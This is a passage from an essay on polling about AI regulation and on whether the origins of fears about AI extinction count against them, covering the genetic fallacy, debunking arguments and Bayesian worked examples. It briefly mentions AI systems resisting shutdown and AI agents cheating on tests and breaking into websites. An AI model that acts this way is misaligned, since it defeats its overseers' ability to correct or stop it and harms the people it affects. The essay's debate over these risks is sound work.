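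Opinions about policy are much stronger. In the spring of 2026, 75 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI. That September, 86 per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 91 per cent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. But people can want rules without fearing extinction. In the same poll, 25 per cent were not concerned about AI threatening human survival, so at least 16 per cent of Americans thought guardrails important without sharing that concern.

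Support for slowing AI development changes fairly little when pollsters change the wording. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. When the question included no arguments on either side, 57 per cent supported a pause. Support was 61 per cent when the question mentioned the technology leaders who wanted a pause, and 60 per cent when it also included their critics' arguments. In September 2026, 55 per cent told Reuters that a slowdown would be good and 13 per cent that it would be bad.

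Fewer people want to stop AI development altogether. Quinnipiac found 30 per cent in favour of halting work on powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and CBS found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. In Politico's poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause and 31 per cent wanted development to continue. Since 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, at least 15 per cent saw that risk but did not favour a pause. Some may doubt that a pause would work, or fear that China would carry on. Others may never have considered the risk before being asked, and may not have connected their answer with the question about a pause.

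## Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

Shyam Sankar called the fear of AI a doomsday cult, and he meant this as a reason to dismiss the fear. Many critics likewise argue that the extinction claim came from films, a cult or a sales pitch, and conclude that it is false.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging an idea only by where it came from. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel discussed it in a 1934 logic textbook, and a clear example begins in the same decade. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders and coined the word *Passivrauchen* (passive smoking). When Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry reminded people of the idea's Nazi origins. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), a Blog of the APA essay that recounts this history, is sympathetic to judging some beliefs by their origins, but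 it rejects the industry's argument because there is overwhelming independent evidence of the harm.

An idea can also have a silly origin and still be right. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves in experiments. Philosophers separate the context of discovery (how someone came to think of an idea) from the context of justification (the reasons for accepting it). *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) dates wide agreement on this distinction to Hans Reichenbach's 1938 book. Like Kekulé's dream, Yudkowsky's teenage reading of Vernor Vinge belongs to the context of discovery.

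C. S. Lewis complained in 1941 that people had stopped asking whether beliefs were justified. He invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone, since he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis thought that people should show that someone is wrong before explaining what led them to the mistake.

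### Debunking arguments

Origins do matter sometimes. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that a bridge is safe has no good reason for the belief, and should give it up on remembering the coin. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of this argument, which has two premises:

- **Causal premise:** some process explains why a person holds a belief.
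- **Epistemic premise:** that process is "off track", meaning that it has no connection with whether the belief is true.

If both premises hold, the person's belief is unjustified. Kahane is mainly interested in moral beliefs that evolution may have given us, but the argument applies to beliefs about any subject.

The causal premise is harder to establish than critics usually assume, because everyone's beliefs have some irrelevant causes. Kahane points out that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this does nothing to discredit relativity. To discredit a belief, an off-track cause has to explain it so fully that good reasons play no part. Kahane also discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease gave Marx the idea, he might later have found good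 reasons for it and kept believing it because of them. Similarly, a researcher might take an interest in AI because of *The Terminator* and then spend ten years testing whether models resist being switched off.

Some explanations of why people hold a belief also support it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, Hinton says he changed his mind and became worried partly because GPT-4 impressed him, and how well GPT-4 works is relevant to how soon machines might outsmart people.

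Debunking arguments are also easy to make. Korman's 2019 survey includes one against believing in trees. Human brains would produce the experience of a tree whenever atoms were arranged in the right way, whether or not those atoms made up a single object. Most people will still believe in trees after hearing this argument, so they should also want more than a plausible story about where engineers' fear of AI came from before deciding that engineers have no good reason for it.

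Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, describe arguments that start from the causes of religious belief and conclude that it is "unjustified and/or false". Someone who learns that his smoke alarm goes off at random should stop treating the noise as evidence of a fire, but he hasn't learned that there is no fire. He should go back to what he would have thought without the alarm.

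The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point about attitudes that evolution has given nearly everyone, such as caring more about future pain than past pain. In a passage that Kahane quotes, he says that "we would all have this attitude even if it was not justified". The popularity of such an attitude is therefore no evidence that it is justified, though it may be.

### An example with numbers

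Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI is a real danger to human survival. This is her prior, the estimate she holds before considering new evidence. She then hears that people inside AI companies are alarmed. To decide how much to revise her prior, she needs to estimate how likely insiders would be to voice alarm if the danger were real, and how likely they would be to do so if it weren't.

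Say these are 0.9 and 0.6. Out of 1,000 possible worlds like hers, the danger is real in 50, and insiders raise the alarm in 45 of those. There is no danger in the other 950, but insiders raise the alarm in 570 of them anyway. She hears the alarm in 615 worlds altogether, and the danger is real in 45 of them:

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7.3%

Her estimate should therefore rise from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. If insiders would voice alarm with probability 0.9 in either case, the same calculation gives 0.045 / 0.9, or 5 per cent. A perfect debunking argument makes the two probabilities equal, so it returns her to her prior of 5 per cent rather than to zero.

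To push her below 5 per cent, a critic would have to show that insiders are *more* likely to sound the alarm when there is no danger. If they sound it with probability 0.6 when there is danger and 0.9 when there is none, her estimate falls to 3.4 per cent. That would be unusual for a witness, and the critic would need separate evidence for it.

If nobody had voiced alarm, that would also have been evidence, and her estimate should have dropped to 1.3 per cent, assuming the original figures of 0.9 and 0.6 are right.

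### What each account does to the two probabilities

Each account of how the belief spread suggests different values for these probabilities. Nobody has measured them, so the figures below only illustrate what would follow if one account were the whole explanation.

| Account | Chance of alarm if the danger is real | Chance of alarm if it isn't | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |
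| Meme | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Network of communities and funders | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| Ideology or religion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.6% |
| Industry, if fear sells weak products | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.4% |
| Industry, if warnings cost the speaker | 0.5 | 0.2 | 11.6% |
| Believers' own account | 0.9 | 0.3 | 13.6% |

James Cameron would have made The Terminator in 1984 whether or not superintelligence was going to be dangerous, so alarm that comes purely from the film is equally likely in either case. People who share a post because it is frightening would also share it in either case. Coxon's warning may be good evidence, but the number of people who saw it doesn't make it stronger evidence.

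The network's funders would probably have paid for safety research and advocacy even if AI were harmless, because they started before anyone could test the claim that it was dangerous. I've put the chance of alarm in that case at 0.8, slightly lower than if AI is dangerous, since some people in the network do change their minds when an argument fails. The figure for an ideology also depends on whether its followers can change their minds. If nothing could reassure them, the chance of alarm should be 0.9 whether AI is dangerous or harmless.

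Commercial incentives can make a warning either weaker or stronger evidence of danger. If fear sells, a warning could count slightly against the danger, because a company with a disappointing product needs hype more than one whose product sells easily. But when people risk losing a job or shares by giving a warning, fewer will speak up whether or not the danger is real, and those with little reason to believe the warning will be the most likely to keep quiet. Warnings then become rarer and more informative. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the probability of a warning if the danger is real and the probability if it isn't, so 0.5 and 0.2 make stronger evidence than 0.9 and 0.6.

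Believers think insiders mostly wait for evidence before becoming alarmed, which would make false alarms uncommon. But that evidence must also be less likely to appear if AI is safe. AI agents might cheat on tests and break into websites even if people always managed to stop them, and insiders might still be alarmed. Believers therefore can't just assume a figure as low as 0.3.

No single category fits everyone who warns of extinction. Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely, has different incentives from someone whose salary comes from a grant to publicise the risk.

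### Apocalypses that didn't happen

Many critics point out that people have long predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. Believers reply that if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would have survived to record it.

This reply applies to fewer forecasts than it seems to, because most of the famous ones were of something short of extinction. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Paul Ehrlich predicted, plenty of others would have survived to say he was right. Some forecasts were also partly right. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium credits some writers between the world wars with foreseeing the bombing of cities, although they overestimated what it would achieve. Other writers made no definite prediction. T. A. Rickard, who wrote a history of mining in 1932, asked whether humanity would mend its ways or let its own weapons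 destroy it, and it is hard to say how a question like that could count as a failed prediction.

The reply is also flawed as it applies to extinction, because survival can be evidence even for someone who could not have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen have all fired at him. It would be more sensible for him to suspect that they meant to miss than to decide that there is nothing to explain because he wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit him. Philosophers still argue about how to apply this to the human species.

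How much a history of survival tells us depends on how confident the forecasters were. Suppose people had given each of twenty separate dangers a 50 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. If they were right, the chance of surviving all twenty would be about one in a million, so our survival would discredit their estimates. If they had given each danger a 5 per cent chance, the chance of surviving all twenty would be 36 per cent. A history of survival is a much better argument against someone who is nearly certain of extinction than against the typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys.

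Past forecasts were also about different technologies. Landau-Taylor himself says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately from the general trend. I think the record is most useful as evidence that intelligent people often expect catastrophe when none is coming. That is a reason to assign a fairly high probability to alarm in a safe world, though a weaker one when the people raising the alarm build the technology themselves.

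### When the experts choose themselves

Most people can't assess a claim about neural networks, so they sensibly defer to people who can. But experts choose what to study, and this self-selection can produce a consensus that has little to do with what they learned.

Kahane gives an example from philosophy. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any pleasant experiences they liked, and most philosophers think our reluctance to plug into it shows that pleasure isn't all that matters. Tim Mulgan pointed out that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and that few of those students become professional philosophers. The agreement among professionals is therefore partly a result of who stayed. The same problem is larger in the philosophy of religion. In a 2009 survey, about 15 per cent of academic philosophers accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with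 about 72 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The specialists might know something their colleagues don't, but many probably took up the subject because they already believed.

A little selection can produce a strong consensus. Suppose 1,000 students hear the argument for the extinction claim and 100 find it convincing. Nobody learns anything new after that, but half of those 100 go into AI safety, along with 1 per cent of the other 900. The field now has 50 believers and 9 doubters, so 85 per cent of its experts accept a claim that convinced only 10 per cent of the people who heard it.

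Selection also works in the other direction, because people who think AI might kill everyone may refuse to build it, or may leave, as Jeffrey Ladish did. The engineers who remain will then be less worried than the people who considered the job. A critic who discounts safety researchers' views because of selection should also discount the optimism of people who build the models.

One way around the problem is to ask people who were experts before they had any view on extinction. Hinton and Bengio qualify, but so does LeCun, and counting only those who changed their minds would bias the result. Surveys of everyone who publishes in a field are better, as long as enough people answer them.

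Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if they took their views from one another. In the earlier example, one alarmed insider raised the estimate from 5 to about 7 per cent. Four insiders who reached the same view independently would raise it to 21 per cent, but if three of them were only repeating the fourth, it would stay at about 7.

### Disbelief has causes too

Kahane warns that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking. Anyone who attacks an opponent's belief on the grounds that it was caused by something unrelated to whether it is true should at least check that their own belief doesn't have a similar cause.

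Such causes are easy to find for disbelief in the extinction claim. An engineer at Nvidia has a salary and probably some shares that would fall if governments slowed AI down. Most people want to keep planning for their children's education and their own retirement, and it is unpleasant to think there may be no point. Some readers will also have dismissed the subject because they disliked the fan fiction, the singing or Sam Bankman-Fried.

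These causes affect how much reassurance counts as evidence, just as a salary or a faith affects how much alarm does. Suppose an executive who sells AI chips would be 95 per cent likely to call the danger a fantasy if it were one, and 90 per cent likely to do so if it were real. Hearing him say so should lower a 5 per cent estimate that the danger is real only to about 4.7 per cent.

People are much better at noticing biases in others than in themselves. In a 2002 study by the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, participants rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. Ballantyne (2015) includes a similar warning about our own biases in the title of his paper, *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*.

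Believers in the risk also attribute their critics' views to mistaken thinking, hidden motives or ignorance. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classify sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". They begin by saying they will implicitly reveal their critics' motivations, but later admit that they can't in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. They also attribute the lack of urgency about AI to a lack of education.

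They are more persuasive when they answer the arguments. They counter Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars by quoting a reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. A reader can judge this reply without knowing anything about Ng's education or employer.

Symmetry doesn't mean that the two sides are equally likely to be right, or that a fair-minded person should choose 50 per cent. If all the testimony on both sides turned out to be worthless, someone who started at 5 per cent would stay at 5, and someone who started at 50 would stay at 50. Much of the disagreement is about where to start, and starting points have causes too. One person may have grown up on films about killer robots, and another may have lived through several technology scares that came to nothing. Kahane thinks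 a belief's origins matter most when people run out of reasons and rely on intuition. Many people's estimates of p(doom), including very low ones, probably rest on intuition in this way.

### Testimony and arguments

An origin story can reduce the weight of testimony. When Coxon reported that AI developers sincerely think their work could kill everyone, the public had to take his word for what his colleagues believed. It was reasonable to ask who his friends were, what he stood to gain and whether he would have said the same thing anyway. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. The weight testimony deserves depends on whether it is first-hand, hearsay or rumour, but even a dishonest person can make a good argument.

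One step in the core argument for the extinction claim is that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Anyone can consider whether this follows. The answer doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's motives for making the argument or on how sincerely other people believe it, so a critic has to find a mistake in the reasoning.

The interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed contain many claims that people can examine in this way. LeCun says that AI breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy says that guaranteeing AI safety for good would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Koçak and colleagues don't say why the speakers argue as they do, but readers can look for weaknesses in either claim without knowing that. They might ask whether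 past breakthroughs spread that quickly, or why safety would require perfection.

In practice, checking an argument is harder than this suggests. About three-quarters of the conclusions in those interviews depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Some premises are forecasts, which nobody can test yet, and others take years of technical training to assess. Ceglowski's advice to judge a strange argument partly from the outside makes more sense here, because people who can't check a premise have to rely on someone else's testimony, and the source of that testimony matters.

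Most people considering the extinction claim can work out for themselves why a machine might resist being switched off, but they have to rely on people like Hinton or LeCun for an idea of how soon anyone could build one that would succeed. If it turned out that a company had paid Hinton to shorten his timeline, they should trust his dates less, but they would have no new reason to doubt that a machine might resist being switched off.
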